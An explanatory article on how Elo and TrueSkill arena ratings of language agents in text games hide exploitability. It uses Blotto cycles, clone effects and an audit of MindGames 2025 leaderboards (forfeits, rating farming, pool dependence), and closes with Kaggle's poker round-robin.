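# Why arena ratings of language agents in games understate exploitability

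## What an arena rating measures and what exploitability measures

A game arena is a platform where computer programs play against each other and are rated on the results. Programmers have compared chess and Go programs this way for decades. More recently, researchers have built arenas for language agents, programs in which a large language model reads the state of a game as text and writes its next move as text. TextArena is an open collection of such games with an online ladder. The MindGames competition at NeurIPS 2025 ran on TextArena's software, and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, runs a Game Arena. Their leaderboards summarize each agent's results over many games as a single number.

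An arena rating summarises how an agent did against the opponents it met. Exploitability, a quantity from game theory, measures how it would do against the opponent best suited to beating it, whether or not anyone has built that opponent. An agent can top a ladder and still lose every game to such an opponent. The difference matters wherever the other side can study an agent before playing it. A bot that bargains, bids or plays cards for money will sooner or later meet people who have looked for its weaknesses, but a ladder of general-purpose competitors may not include anyone who has done so.

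*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argued for measuring models against each other because they were approaching the top of fixed tests, and people might soon be unable to write harder ones. Games between models have no such ceiling, since the results can always separate two models that differ in ability. Anyone could submit a model to the platform. By the time the paper appeared, it had rated 283 models, including 64 official entries that it hosted itself. Human players shared a single place on the ladder under the name "Humanity".

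An arena rating depends on the agent's opponent pool, meaning which other agents played and how often the agent met each of them. It therefore has no fixed reference point, such as the questions on an exam. In a round-robin, the simplest schedule, every pair of agents plays the same number of games. Online ladders often pair agents of similar strength instead.

### Three players in a circle

A single round of Colonel Blotto is enough to define the terms that follow. In the competition version that *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes, two players each allocate up to 20 units among three fields, A, B and C, without seeing the other's allocation. The larger force takes a field, and whoever takes the majority of fields wins the round. A full match has nine rounds.

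Suppose agent X always sends 7, 7 and 6 units to the three fields, agent Y always sends 10, 5 and 5, and agent Z always sends 8, 8 and 4.

- X beats Y. It loses field A but takes B and C, 7 against 5 and 6 against 5.
- Y beats Z, taking A by 10 to 8 and C by 5 to 4.
- Z beats X, taking A and B by 8 to 7 each.

Results form a cycle when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Cycles are much more common in some games than in others, but they do occur among serious programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival program called Zen. One AlphaGo version beat the other in 70% of games, the losing version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the winning version in 60% of games. No ranking of the three programs fits all of these results.

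### Elo and the Bradley–Terry model

The rating system that Arpad Elo developed for chess in 1959 does put players in an order, because it gives each of them one number. The difference between two numbers yields a predicted chance of winning:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Equal ratings mean an even game. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After each game the winner takes points from the loser in proportion to how surprising the result was:

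new r_i = old r_i + K × (result − predicted chance)

Here the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a step size, usually 16 or 32. When two equally rated players meet and K is 32, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16.

The statistical model underneath is older than its use in machine learning and goes by the name Bradley–Terry. Give each agent a positive strength, equal to 10^(r/400). The chance that i beats j is then i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, which is the Elo formula rewritten. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, treat Elo's game-by-game updates as a way of estimating this model. As games accumulate, the ratings tend towards the values that make the observed results most likely. They also proved that this resting point exists and is unique for any set of win rates between 0 and 1 and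 any connected schedule, cycles or no cycles. (Their condition needs some care at the extremes, as an agent that wins every game will show below.)

Balduzzi and colleagues state that ratings in a round-robin stop changing exactly when each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

Now enter one X, eight copies of Y and one Z in a round-robin. Two Ys make identical moves and draw, which counts as half a win. X beats all eight Ys and loses to Z, for a total of 8 out of 9. Z beats only X and scores 1. Each Y scores 4½. The totals are symmetrical about the Ys, so X must stand as far above Y as Z stands below. Write d for that distance and P(d) for the chance of winning with a lead of d. X's predicted total has to equal its actual one:

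8 × P(d) + P(2d) = 8

If o is the odds corresponding to a lead of d, this becomes o³ − 7o² − 8 = 0, whose only positive solution is about 7.16. Odds of 7.16 to one correspond to a lead of 342 Elo points, so X is rated +342, every Y is rated 0 and Z is rated −342.

The fitted model predicts that X beats each Y 88% of the time and Z 98% of the time, but X actually always beats each Y and always loses to Z. The two errors cancel in X's total wins, which is all the fit has to match. A different agent, X′, that really did win 88% of its games against each Y and 98% against Z would get the same +342 in a pool where Z and the Ys also scored as the model predicts. The rating therefore can't distinguish an agent with a fatal weakness in the pool from one with none. Balduzzi and colleagues show more generally that many different tables of win rates produce identical Elo ratings.

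If the pool instead contains one X, one Y and eight Zs, X beats one opponent and loses to eight. The same calculation, with the roles rotated, puts Y at +342, the Zs at 0 and X at −342. X has dropped from first place to last without changing how it plays. With one of each, all three agents get the same rating, so the model predicts an even game in every pairing, although every result is certain beforehand.

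Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates if and only if, for every three agents i, j and k, the logarithms of the odds that i beats j, that j beats k and that k beats i sum to zero. A cycle, in which each agent usually beats the next, always fails this test because all three logarithms have the same sign. In their Go example, the fitted Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

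### Copies of an agent, and the schedule

The eight Ys are clones, meaning copies of one agent or agents that play almost identically. Clones can fill an arena without anyone cheating, because developers test several checkpoints of one model, or one model at several settings, and enter them all. Guertler and colleagues placed no formal limit on submissions and encouraged researchers to enter variants under distinct names. In the Blotto ranking for unrestricted models at MindGames, seven of the top ten entries came from a single team. Their names indicate that they are variants of one submission that differ in training step or sampling temperature. The names don't show how similarly the seven played, but if they played alike, an agent that happened to beat one of them would have collected the same win seven times.

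*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) points out that in rock-paper-scissors, a rock player gets a high Elo score once enough scissors players join the tournament.

Clones distort Elo's predictions even when there is no cycle among the agents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only about 63% of the time. This happens because Elo chains results together. Multiplying odds of 55 to 45 by odds of 52 to 48 implies that A should beat C in about 57% of games, and each added copy of B gives those two narrow results more weight in the fit and the lopsided result between A and C less. Lanctot and colleagues therefore want rankings to stay the same when near-duplicates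 are added, a property they call clone consistency. Elo lacks this property, while rating methods that reweight opponents can have it but have other drawbacks.

Ratings depend on the schedule as well as on who enters. Hamilton and colleagues proved that whenever no set of ratings can reproduce the true win rates, at least two schedules give the same players different final ratings, even if they play the same way in both. Their proof uses schedules without loops, in which only one chain of games connects any two players. For example, suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 75% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 191 Elo points per pairing. If X and Z each play only Y, X ends up 191 points above Y and 382 above Z. If X and Y each play only Z, X ends up 191 points below Z. Microsoft's researchers reported that some Xbox Live users protected or boosted their ratings by choosing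 their opponents carefully.

### TrueSkill

That observation comes from *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel), which introduced the rating system that TextArena and MindGames both adopted. Elo handles games between two players, while TrueSkill also handles teams and games with three or more sides. For each agent, TrueSkill keeps a mean μ, the current estimate of skill, and a standard deviation σ, the uncertainty about that estimate. A new agent starts at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3.

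The model assumes that an agent's performance in any one game equals its skill plus random noise. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. The order of the performances gives the order of finish, and two performances within a small margin of each other count as a draw. After a game, Bayes' rule combines the earlier estimates with the result, and the system stores the answer as a new mean and a new standard deviation for every participant. For two players, leaving draws aside, the change in the means comes to

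winner: μ_w rises by (σ_w² / c) × v(t)

loser: μ_l falls by (σ_l² / c) × v(t)

where t = (μ_w − μ_l)/c, and c² adds up both players' uncertainty and the noise of the game itself. The factor v(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t divided by the area to its left. It is large when the winner was the underdog and close to zero when the favourite won, so surprises move the ratings most. An agent with a large σ moves further than one that has already played a lot. When two newcomers meet, the winner goes to about 29.2 and the loser to about 20.8, and both values of σ shrink from 8.3 to 7.2. Xbox Live sorted its leaderboards by μ − 3σ, a cautious figure that starts every newcomer at zero.

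Like Elo, TrueSkill places every agent on a single line, so it cannot represent a cycle. *MINDGAMES* also acknowledges that any rating depends on the schedule. The uncertainty σ measures doubt about an agent's position on that line, given the games played so far, not how exploitable the agent is. If X plays a thousand games, nearly all of them against Ys, its σ will become very small, but X will still lose every game to Z.

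### Best responses and exploitability

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A best response to an agent is a strategy that scores highest against it, assuming the agent keeps playing the same way. Z is a best response to X because it scores 1 against X, which is the maximum. Likewise, X is a best response to Y, and Y is a best response to Z.

In Blotto, a player who knows the opponent's allocation can beat it by copying it and then moving two units out of one field, one to each of the other two. The player wins those two fields by one unit each. Against X's 7, 7 and 6, moving two units out of the last field gives 8, 8 and 4, which is Z's allocation. The method always works because any division of 20 units over three fields puts at least two units in some field. So for any agent that always makes the same division, there is an opponent that beats it every game.

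The other ingredient is the value of the game, the average score that a player can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. A theorem of John von Neumann's says that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, where zero-sum means that whatever one side gains the other loses. Blotto treats both players alike, so its value is ½. Exploitability is the distance by which an agent falls short of the value when it faces a best response:

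exploitability = value of the game − score against a best response

On this scale, exploitability runs from 0 to ½. X, Y and Z all score 0 against a best response, so all three have the maximum exploitability of ½. Their ratings, however, ranged from −342 to +342, and their order changed when the pool of opponents changed. Exploitability depends only on the agent and the rules of the game, so adding eight Zs to a tournament does not change it.

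Many opponents beat these agents. Of the 231 ways to divide all 20 units over three fields, 57 beat X, 65 beat Y, 62 beat Z, and 22 beat all three. For example, the allocation 4, 9 and 7 beats each agent by winning fields B and C. It wins them by 9 to 7 and 7 to 6 against X, by 9 to 5 and 7 to 5 against Y, and by 9 to 8 and 7 to 4 against Z.

Call that allocation W. None of the tournaments above included it, which matters most for an agent that mixes its moves. Suppose agent M picks X's, Y's or Z's allocation at random with equal probability. Against X, it wins a third of its games, draws a third and loses a third, for an average of ½. It also averages ½ against Y and Z, so no agent in the pool has an edge over it. But W beats M in every game, because W beats whichever of the three allocations M picks. For the same reason, W beats every mixture of X, Y and Z, whatever the proportions.

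W is also exploitable, since 5, 10 and 5 beats it. An agent with zero exploitability in this game has to randomise over a wider set of allocations than those three. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists, and for a game this small a computer can find it by linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

Most games that language agents play are too large for anyone to list every strategy, so researchers look for an exploiter, an opponent trained or fitted to beat one particular agent. An exploiter's results give only a lower bound on exploitability. If it wins 70% of its games, the agent scores 0.3 against it, and the agent's exploitability is at least 0.2. A better exploiter might raise that figure. If the search finds no exploiter that beats the agent, the agent may be sound, or the search may have been too weak.

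### Two gaps between the average and the worst case

An agent's lowest score against any single opponent in its pool is its worst matchup. Three scores then fall into a fixed order:

average over the pool ≥ worst matchup ≥ score against a best response

The first step holds because an average cannot lie below its smallest term. The second holds because a best response is the harshest opponent the rules allow, so nobody in the pool can do worse damage. (The scores here are true long-run averages. With a handful of games per pairing, luck can push an observed worst matchup below the true one.)

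The averaging gap is the difference between an agent's average score and its score in its worst matchup. It comes from summarising the results as an average, and anyone with the full table of results can work it out. The coverage gap is the difference between the agent's score in its worst matchup and its score against a best response. It comes from the limited set of opponents that entered the arena, and no analysis of the existing games can close it.

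| Agent | Opponents it meets | Average | Worst matchup | Against a best response | Averaging gap | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | eight Ys, one Z | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| X | one Y, eight Zs | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| X | nine Ys | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M | X, Y and Z equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Exploitability is ½ in every row. When X faces eight Ys and a Z, the results contain evidence of its weakness, and publishing the worst matchup would reveal it. When X faces nine Ys, it wins every game, so the results contain no such evidence. X also has no finite Elo rating in this case, because any finite lead would predict an occasional loss. The row for M is the most worrying because its results look perfectly balanced in every pairing, and a reader who checked them for cycles and bad matchups would find nothing wrong.

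The inequality starts from an average score, while an arena publishes a rating, but in a round-robin both rank agents in the same order. A higher-rated agent has a better predicted chance than a lower-rated one against every third agent, and is favoured when the two meet, so its predicted total score is higher. Ratings are fitted so that predicted totals equal actual totals, which means its actual score is higher too. On an uneven schedule, the rating also adjusts for the estimated strength of the opponents, but this adjustment uses the same games against the same opponents.

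A rating therefore contains no estimate of exploitability. Elo and TrueSkill are designed to predict results between members of a pool, which they may do well or badly. Readers understate exploitability when they take a high rating as a sign that an agent is hard to beat. A poor average does set a lower bound, since an agent that averages 0.3 over its pool must have an exploitability of at least 0.2. A good average sets no bound in either direction, so an agent that averages 0.89 may have any exploitability from zero to the maximum.

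### More than two players, or payoffs that do not sum to zero

Everything so far assumes two players with opposed interests. An opponent that maximises its own score then also minimises the agent's, so its best response is the agent's worst case. With a third player, the two can differ.

In one simple game, three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who ends up alone in their choice pays one unit to each of the others. If all three toss fair coins, everyone breaks even on average, and no player can do better by changing strategy while the other two keep theirs. By that standard, the coin-tosser has no weakness. But if the other two both play heads every time, the coin-tosser is the odd one out in half the games and pays two units each time, an average loss of one unit per game. No other strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss, because the two opponents can both play whichever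 side the player chooses less often. A strategy that seems to have no weakness against independent opponents can therefore still lose to two whose choices happen to match, even if they never communicate.

For such games researchers report a different quantity, the gain that one player could make from a best response while the strategies of all the others stay fixed:

gain for player i = i's best achievable score, others unchanged − i's present score

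If the gain is zero for every player, the group is in equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the gain is closely tied to ordinary exploitability because one player's gain is the other's loss. In other games, it measures how stable a group of strategies is, which gives less information about any one agent.

The three-player prisoner's dilemma at MindGames shows how weak a test it is to check only whether any player could gain by changing strategy alone. Each pair of players scores 3 points apiece if both cooperate and 1 apiece if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose the game lasts a single round and points are the payoff. If all three cooperate, each collects 6, and any one of them could collect 10 by defecting against the other two. If all three defect, each collects 2, and a player who switched to cooperation would drop to 0. Universal defection therefore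 passes the test, even though it gives each player only a third of the points they would get if everyone cooperated.

This measure again depends on the pool, because the gain changes with the other strategies held fixed, and someone has to choose them. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) note in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that with more than two players, or without zero-sum payoffs, finding an equilibrium belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists consider intractable. A six-player hidden-role game such as Secret Mafia, another of the MindGames events, has no single exploitability figure with the meaning it has in Blotto.

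### Safe players that rank low

A player that can't be exploited can also get a low rating. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that chooses each move at random with probability ⅓ has zero exploitability, but it averages exactly ½ against every opponent because it never takes advantage of a pattern. Suppose this player enters a round-robin with one agent that always plays rock and eight that always play scissors. Rock averages 8½ points out of 9 and the random player 4½, so the Elo fit places rock roughly 460 points higher, even though an agent that always played paper would beat rock every time. That gap predicts that rock will average 93% against the random player, but the true average is 50%.

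This sort of reversal can happen without a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-player games in which the first player beats both of the others narrowly and the second beats the third heavily. If the narrow win rates are 55% and the heavy one is 95%, the first player totals 1.10 expected wins over its two pairings and the second totals 1.40. Elo in a round-robin therefore ranks the second player on top, even though it loses to the first. The second player's win rate in its worst matchup is 45%, compared with 55% for the first. A developer who tunes an agent for its place on a ladder therefore has a reason to pursue heavy wins over weak entrants, even if the agent does somewhat worse against strong ones.

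## MindGames at NeurIPS 2025: a TrueSkill ladder for text games

TextArena went online in January 2025 as a website where language models played text games against each other and against human visitors. Researchers at A*STAR, Singapore's science agency, built it with a colleague from IBM. Guertler and colleagues list 74 games, some unfinished, of which 16 are for one player, 47 for two and 11 for larger groups. They include tic-tac-toe, chess, poker, auctions and Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances.

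To join the online ladder, a developer registers a model's name and picks the games it will play. The server finds opponents, sends the model a text description of the position at each turn, extracts a move from the reply and updates the ratings when the game ends. Every model starts at the usual TrueSkill mean of 25. Guertler and colleagues chose TrueSkill partly because it reached a reliable estimate sooner than Elo did in their tests. According to TextArena's *How We Calculate TrueSkill*, the site runs a modified version. The platform also breaks ratings down by skill. Each game has up to five weighted tags, such as bluffing or persuasion, and a model's bluffing score is a weighted average of its ratings in the games with that tag. Like the ratings, these scores depend on the opponent pool.

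The founders had good reasons to prefer a ladder to a fixed test. Leon Guertler pointed out in IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* that programs had become superhuman at chess, but nobody knew what superhuman negotiation would look like. Nobody can write an answer key for such a skill, but an opponent can still make the task hard, and it gets harder as better models enter. A ladder can also run continuously, producing nearly unlimited training data. When IBM Research described the site, 216 models had played more than 100,000 games, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with a rating of 29.6.

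### A summer ladder and a frozen final

The MindGames competition took this approach to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge* describes its subject as "theory of mind", which includes modelling what others believe, detecting deception and coordinating under uncertainty. Yao (2025), in *Neurips 2025 Competition (Call for Participation)*, presented live matches against other teams as the main attraction. Entrants could test their agents against the best current ones, learn from rivals' strategies and revise their own agents between games.

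In all, 76 teams entered 944 agents. The Efficient division admitted only open models with up to 8 billion parameters, while the Unlimited division admitted anything. The agents played four games:

- **Colonel Blotto**, in the nine-round form described earlier.
- **Three-player Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma**, with five rounds. In each round the players chat and then choose whether to cooperate with or defect against each opponent. Whoever has the most points at the end wins, and everyone else loses.
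- **Codenames**, for two teams of two. A spymaster, who knows which of 25 words belong to the team, gives one-word clues, and an operative guesses the words.
- **Secret Mafia**, for six players with hidden roles. Two of them, the mafia, choose a victim each night, and by day all the survivors debate and vote someone out. The mafia win once they are at least as numerous as the others.

The first stage was an open ladder that ran from July 7 to October 7, 2025. Teams could enter at any time and replace their agents as often as they liked, and the organisers added baseline agents to keep waits for games short. The second stage, from October 24 to November 10, started from fresh ratings, and qualifying teams could no longer change their agents. The organisers ran the Efficient agents themselves in one shared pool over three days, while Unlimited agents played on the live server over two weekends.

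The organisers later released records of 29,571 games, 25,307 from the first stage and 4,264 from the second. The records contain every observation and move, including the exact text of invalid moves, and the name of each opponent. The organisers could use these logs to audit their own leaderboards, which is a strong advantage of this kind of arena.

### Games decided by someone else's mistake

Language agents often write moves that the game cannot accept. The consequences differed from game to game:

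| Game | Second-stage games | Games with an error | Effect of an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | One retry, then the agent loses the match |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | The server replaces it with "cooperate" |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | An illegal clue ends the game at once |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | For a vote, one retry, then elimination; the server silently corrects some night actions |

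The error count of zero for the prisoner's dilemma is partly an artefact. An agent that failed to write a legal choice cooperated by default, which scores badly against a defector, but the game continued without counting an error.

Errors dominated the Secret Mafia games. The top Efficient agent, from the team RLGaming, made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while another player made one in 129. In 61 games, the other player's error was serious enough to count as a forfeit. Only one of the 130 games was free of errors by any player, and the second- and third-placed agents also had one error-free game each. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve for a full game. The organisers concluded that an agent could climb this leaderboard largely by surviving while others failed, which they called an error-survival confound.

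Most of the errors in the games RLGaming's agent played involved one opponent. The Efficient ranking for Secret Mafia lists seven agents, and their game counts add up to 798, exactly the number of seats in 133 six-player games, so they seem to have played only each other. If so, an agent from the team Order of the Phoenix took part in all but one of the games and made errors in 111. RLGaming's agent missed only three games, so it played in at least 108 of those 111. The organisers could have changed most of the games behind the top rating by removing that one opponent.

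The same arithmetic shows that errors in Codenames hurt teammates as well as helping opponents. Five Efficient agents shared 74 games, of which 43 ended with an illegal clue. The counts of errors by "opponents" add up to 129, or three for every forfeit, so each error must have been counted for the offender's teammate as well as for the two players on the other team. That teammate lost because of another agent's error, so a Codenames rating depended partly on which partners an agent happened to get.

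The organisers propose a rule for recognising this problem in other arenas. They advise reading a leaderboard position as robustness to others' failures, and not as strategic skill, when two conditions hold:

- more than roughly 30% of games contain an error, and
- the median game that breaks off does so before half its expected length.

Secret Mafia easily meets the first condition and appears to meet the second, although the published game lengths are averages, not medians. Codenames exceeds the error threshold, but its broken-off games ran for a larger share of their normal length, and the organisers treat it as an intermediate case. Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma pass. The organisers picked thresholds that reproduce their own ordering of the four games, so the rule still needs to be tested on an arena that wasn't used to set them.

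### Corleone's 73 wins

The rule applies to a whole game, and one agent's record can be far worse than the game's overall error rate suggests. These are the Efficient results for Blotto, with wins worked out from the published percentages:

| Team | Rating | Games | Wins | Wins by opponent's forfeit | Games without a forfeit | Wins in those games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 36.8 | 98 | 85 | 1 | 97 | 84 |
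| STARS | 31.8 | 105 | 65 | 2 | 103 | 63 |
| RLGaming | 29.8 | 243 | 117 | 3 | 240 | 114 |
| Corleone | 17.4 | 183 | 73 | 71 | 112 | 2 |
| Odyssean | 5.5 | 79 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Corleone's 40% win rate overstates its skill, because 71 of its 73 wins were forfeits. It won only 2 of the 112 games in which its opponent played legal moves.

All 71 forfeits seem to have come from Odyssean's agent, which forfeited 77 of its 79 games. The other four agents never forfeited, and the forfeits they benefited from also add up to 77 (1 + 2 + 3 + 71). The matchmaker therefore gave Corleone at least 71 games against an opponent that could hardly make a legal move, and gave In2AI at most three.

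Excluding the forfeits also raises the lower bound on Corleone's exploitability that follows from its average score. Over all its games, Corleone averaged at least 0.40, counting draws as half. Its exploitability is therefore at least about 0.1 if none of its games were draws, and the bound is slightly lower if some were. Without the forfeits, its average is at most 0.08, even if it played in every draw in the pool, so the bound rises to at least 0.42 out of a possible 0.5. Corleone was nearly as exploitable as a Blotto player can be, but its average over all games mostly obscured this because it included the games against Odyssean.

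No such bound is available for In2AI, because it won most of its games.

### Ratings from different pools

In2AI trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and entered the same model in both divisions. In Blotto, it was rated 36.8 in the Efficient division, while In2AI's entries among the Unlimited top ten were rated between 39.8 and 44.5. Different sampling settings may account for some of this difference, but the two divisions also had different pools of agents, so their ratings are not on a common scale.

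Secret Mafia gives a more extreme example. The Unlimited winner, Revac_8, won 82.7% of its games but finished with a rating of 13.9, far below the 25 it started with. RLGaming's Efficient agent won less often, 73.1% of the time, and finished at 27.2. Over many games, TrueSkill lowers an agent's rating if it wins less often than predicted, so Revac_8's predicted win rate must have been even higher than 82.7%. The baselines may be the reason, because they stayed in the Unlimited pool with ratings frozen at their first-stage levels. A newcomer that starts at 25 among opponents rated near zero is a heavy favourite from its first game. One apparent baseline, which ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, played 538 games and had a rating of −3.7.

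Even within one pool, the order of ratings can differ from the order of results. In the Unlimited ranking for Blotto, an RLGaming agent came first with 77.8% wins, ahead of an In2AI agent with 96.8%. There are two likely explanations:

- **The opponents.** TrueSkill gives little credit for beating weak opponents, so the RLGaming agent may have had the harder schedule. As seven of the top ten entries were variants from In2AI, its schedule may also have included many games against near-copies of one agent.
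- **The number of games.** The In2AI agent had played only 31, against 162 for the leader. Its rating was 44.5 with a σ of 2.2, and the leader's was 46.0 with a σ of 0.9. The uncertainty was therefore larger than the gap between them.

TrueSkill can describe the second problem through σ. It cannot describe the first, since the published ranking gives no opponents' names.

The competition's final scores add another layer of averaging. An agent's score for the track that combined Blotto, Codenames and the prisoner's dilemma is the unweighted mean of its three ratings. RLGaming's Efficient agent took third place in that track with 25.8, although it won only about 5 of its 257 games of the prisoner's dilemma. An opponent who could choose the game could have beaten it almost every time, but this weakness isn't visible in its overall score.

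In the same game, In2AI's agent won 191 of 195. It could hardly have won more often against these opponents, even though a relative ranking may have no ceiling in principle. Its results therefore couldn't show whether it was very good, perfect, or beatable by a sufficiently unusual opponent.

### Farming the baselines, fitting the pool

During the first stage, some agents raised their ratings by repeatedly playing the organisers' baselines, which were weak, never changed and were always online. The organisers called this rating farming.

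TrueSkill raises a rating less for an expected win, so farming a baseline helps an agent most when it wins more often than the two ratings predict. A developer can make this happen at will by finding a weakness in a baseline that never changes. In effect, the farming agents exploited the baselines, and their ratings rose as if they had become better players in general.

For the second stage, the organisers matched entrants mostly with each other, fixed the baselines' ratings and required more games (at least 50 in Secret Mafia and 30 in each other game). They report that these changes reduced the incentive to farm. The change in matchmaking probably mattered most, because freezing the baselines' ratings would not have stopped farming by itself. Entrants could still gain points from a baseline with a fixed rating by beating it more often than predicted.

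The fix left few qualified agents, and many pairings were rare. The organisers think ratings would be steadier with more than 15 agents active at once in each track. The Efficient pool for Blotto had five agents. In the Unlimited ranking for Codenames, the highest-rated agent had won its only game but had not played enough games to qualify.

Training can also unintentionally fit an agent to particular opponents. RLGaming fine-tuned its Efficient agent on games from rule-based players, reinforcement-learning agents and commercial language models, but reported that the agent's Blotto play still converged on countering specific opponents' allocations. Such an agent does well when the pool contains those allocations. Those results give little idea of how it would play against other allocations, and an opponent can learn to anticipate its regular counter-moves.

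In the prisoner's dilemma, RLGaming's trained agents tended to defect against everyone. This strategy loses when the other two players cooperate with each other and defect only against the constant defector. Each of the two then earns 3 + 1 = 4 points per round, while the constant defector earns 1 + 1 = 2. The agent's five wins in 257 games would fit this pattern, although the published totals don't show how its opponents played.

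Another team, Odyssean, found that training against a single opponent led to overfitting, while training against several made learning unstable. In2AI avoided self-play and trained against outside models, first gpt-oss-120b with varied instructions and later GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and a large Qwen model. Two rival teams ran GPT-5 in the Unlimited division, so In2AI had already trained against the model they used. This was sensible preparation, but it may have raised the agent's rating more than it would improve its play against other kinds of opponents.

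Guertler and Cheng (2025), in *MindGames (NeurIPS 2025 Competition)*, showed prospective entrants a training recipe with a similar limitation, in that it measures progress against opponents that are not trying to find the agent's weaknesses. They trained a Qwen model through self-play and tracked its win rate against one fixed opponent, a small Gemini model. The win rate more than doubled in most of the games. They then proposed a further check against a second model, GPT-4.1 nano, with 16 games of each type. Guertler and Cheng themselves called reading such win-rate curves "tealeaf reading", and they recommended experimenting with the choice of training opponents.

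### The missing table of pairings

The organisers' audit shows that the ratings depended heavily on who else was playing and how those players failed. It did not measure exploitability, since nobody trained an opponent against any finalist. It also did not examine the worst matchup, which requires only the existing games.

The published totals are not enough to determine any agent's worst matchup, even the winner's. The five Efficient agents played 354 games of Blotto, and RLGaming's agent took part in 243. Of the other 111, at least 74 involved Odyssean, because RLGaming met Odyssean at most five times. That leaves no more than 37 games among In2AI, STARS and Corleone. In2AI met Odyssean no more than three times, so at least 58 of its 98 games were against RLGaming's agent. In2AI's top rating in this pool therefore rests mainly on results against one opponent, which won fewer than half its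 games.

In2AI failed to win 13 games, and the leaderboard totals don't show which opponents those games were against. In2AI could have met second-placed STARS exactly 13 times, lost every game and beaten everyone else, which would give it an average of 0.87 overall but 0 against STARS. It could also have dropped a few games to each rival and had no bad matchup.

The released records can settle the question. Each record lists the players and the result, so a short program could tabulate the results for the ten pairings among the five Efficient agents, mark the pairings with too few games and look for cycles. The organisers' analysis includes no such table, and nobody else appears to have published one, or a search for cycles, from these games.

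The audit also includes a comparison of the agents' replies, but this is only indirect evidence of how similar their strategies were. The organisers converted each agent's replies into numerical vectors with a text-embedding model, averaged them and measured how similar the averages were. In Blotto, the top three Efficient agents came out close together, and the organisers suggest that winning strategies occupy a fairly narrow region. If so, the strongest agents had tested each other against only a narrow range of play. But strategies can differ in effect even when the text is similar. In the earlier Blotto example, X's allocation of 7, 7 and 6 looks almost the same as Z's 8, 8 and 4, yet Z beats X every time. The organisers also caution that a rigid answer format makes replies look alike.

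A separate Blotto experiment deliberately varied the opponent pool. *Not Yet* (2026) reports three round-robin tournaments with strategies from more than 200 people and a set of popular language models. The second tournament added the models' strategies to the pool, and the third included equal numbers of human and model strategies so that neither kind would outnumber the other. The human strategies did better overall. Many of the models' strategies resembled simple templates. This suggests that an opponent who can guess the template can choose an allocation that beats it, a weakness that round-robins are not designed to measure.

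Teams at MindGames had little reason to look for such opponents. A team that built an agent solely to beat In2AI would have gained points in that pairing and probably lost them in the others. In the second stage, teams could not revise their agents after seeing rivals play, so they could not exploit any weakness they spotted in the leader.

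## Heads-up poker: a 900,000-hand round-robin and earlier tests of poker programs

At MindGames, some agents played one opponent dozens of times and another hardly at all, and several ratings rested on a few dozen games. Kaggle Game Arena avoids both problems in poker by having each pair of models play 20,000 hands. Its results show what an average leaves out even when all pairs play equally often and most of the luck has cancelled out.

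Google opened Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess exhibition between eight language models. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the official rankings come from a separate all-play-all schedule, which was meant to give a "statistically robust and definitive measure of performance". *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced two more games, poker and the hidden-role game Werewolf.

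Teams at MindGames built and tuned their own agents. Game Arena runs commercial models through their public interfaces, with default settings and no tools or extra training, and connects them all to a game with the same open-source software. Nobody tunes an entrant to the pool, which removes one way of inflating a rating, but the pool also lacks opponents designed to beat particular models.

In the first results reported in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of models played 40 games of chess, and a model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest Elo rating, 1325, on a scale that sets the lowest-rated model to zero. All the models tended to play the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers ran a second round-robin from 20 popular openings. The ranking barely changed, so it did not depend on one familiar opening.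 But the second round-robin had the same opponents, and none of them searched for positions that a particular rival plays badly.

### Ten models and 45 pairings

The poker benchmark uses heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold and give up the pot, call the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to all their chips. Before the deal, one player posts a small blind and the other a big blind twice as large, both forced bets. Both players start every hand of the benchmark with 100 big blinds.

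The platform shuffles the decks in advance and deals each sequence of 100 hands twice, with the players' seats and cards swapped the second time. Both models therefore get the same good and bad cards. This removes much of the luck but not all, because the two versions of a hand diverge as soon as the models act differently.

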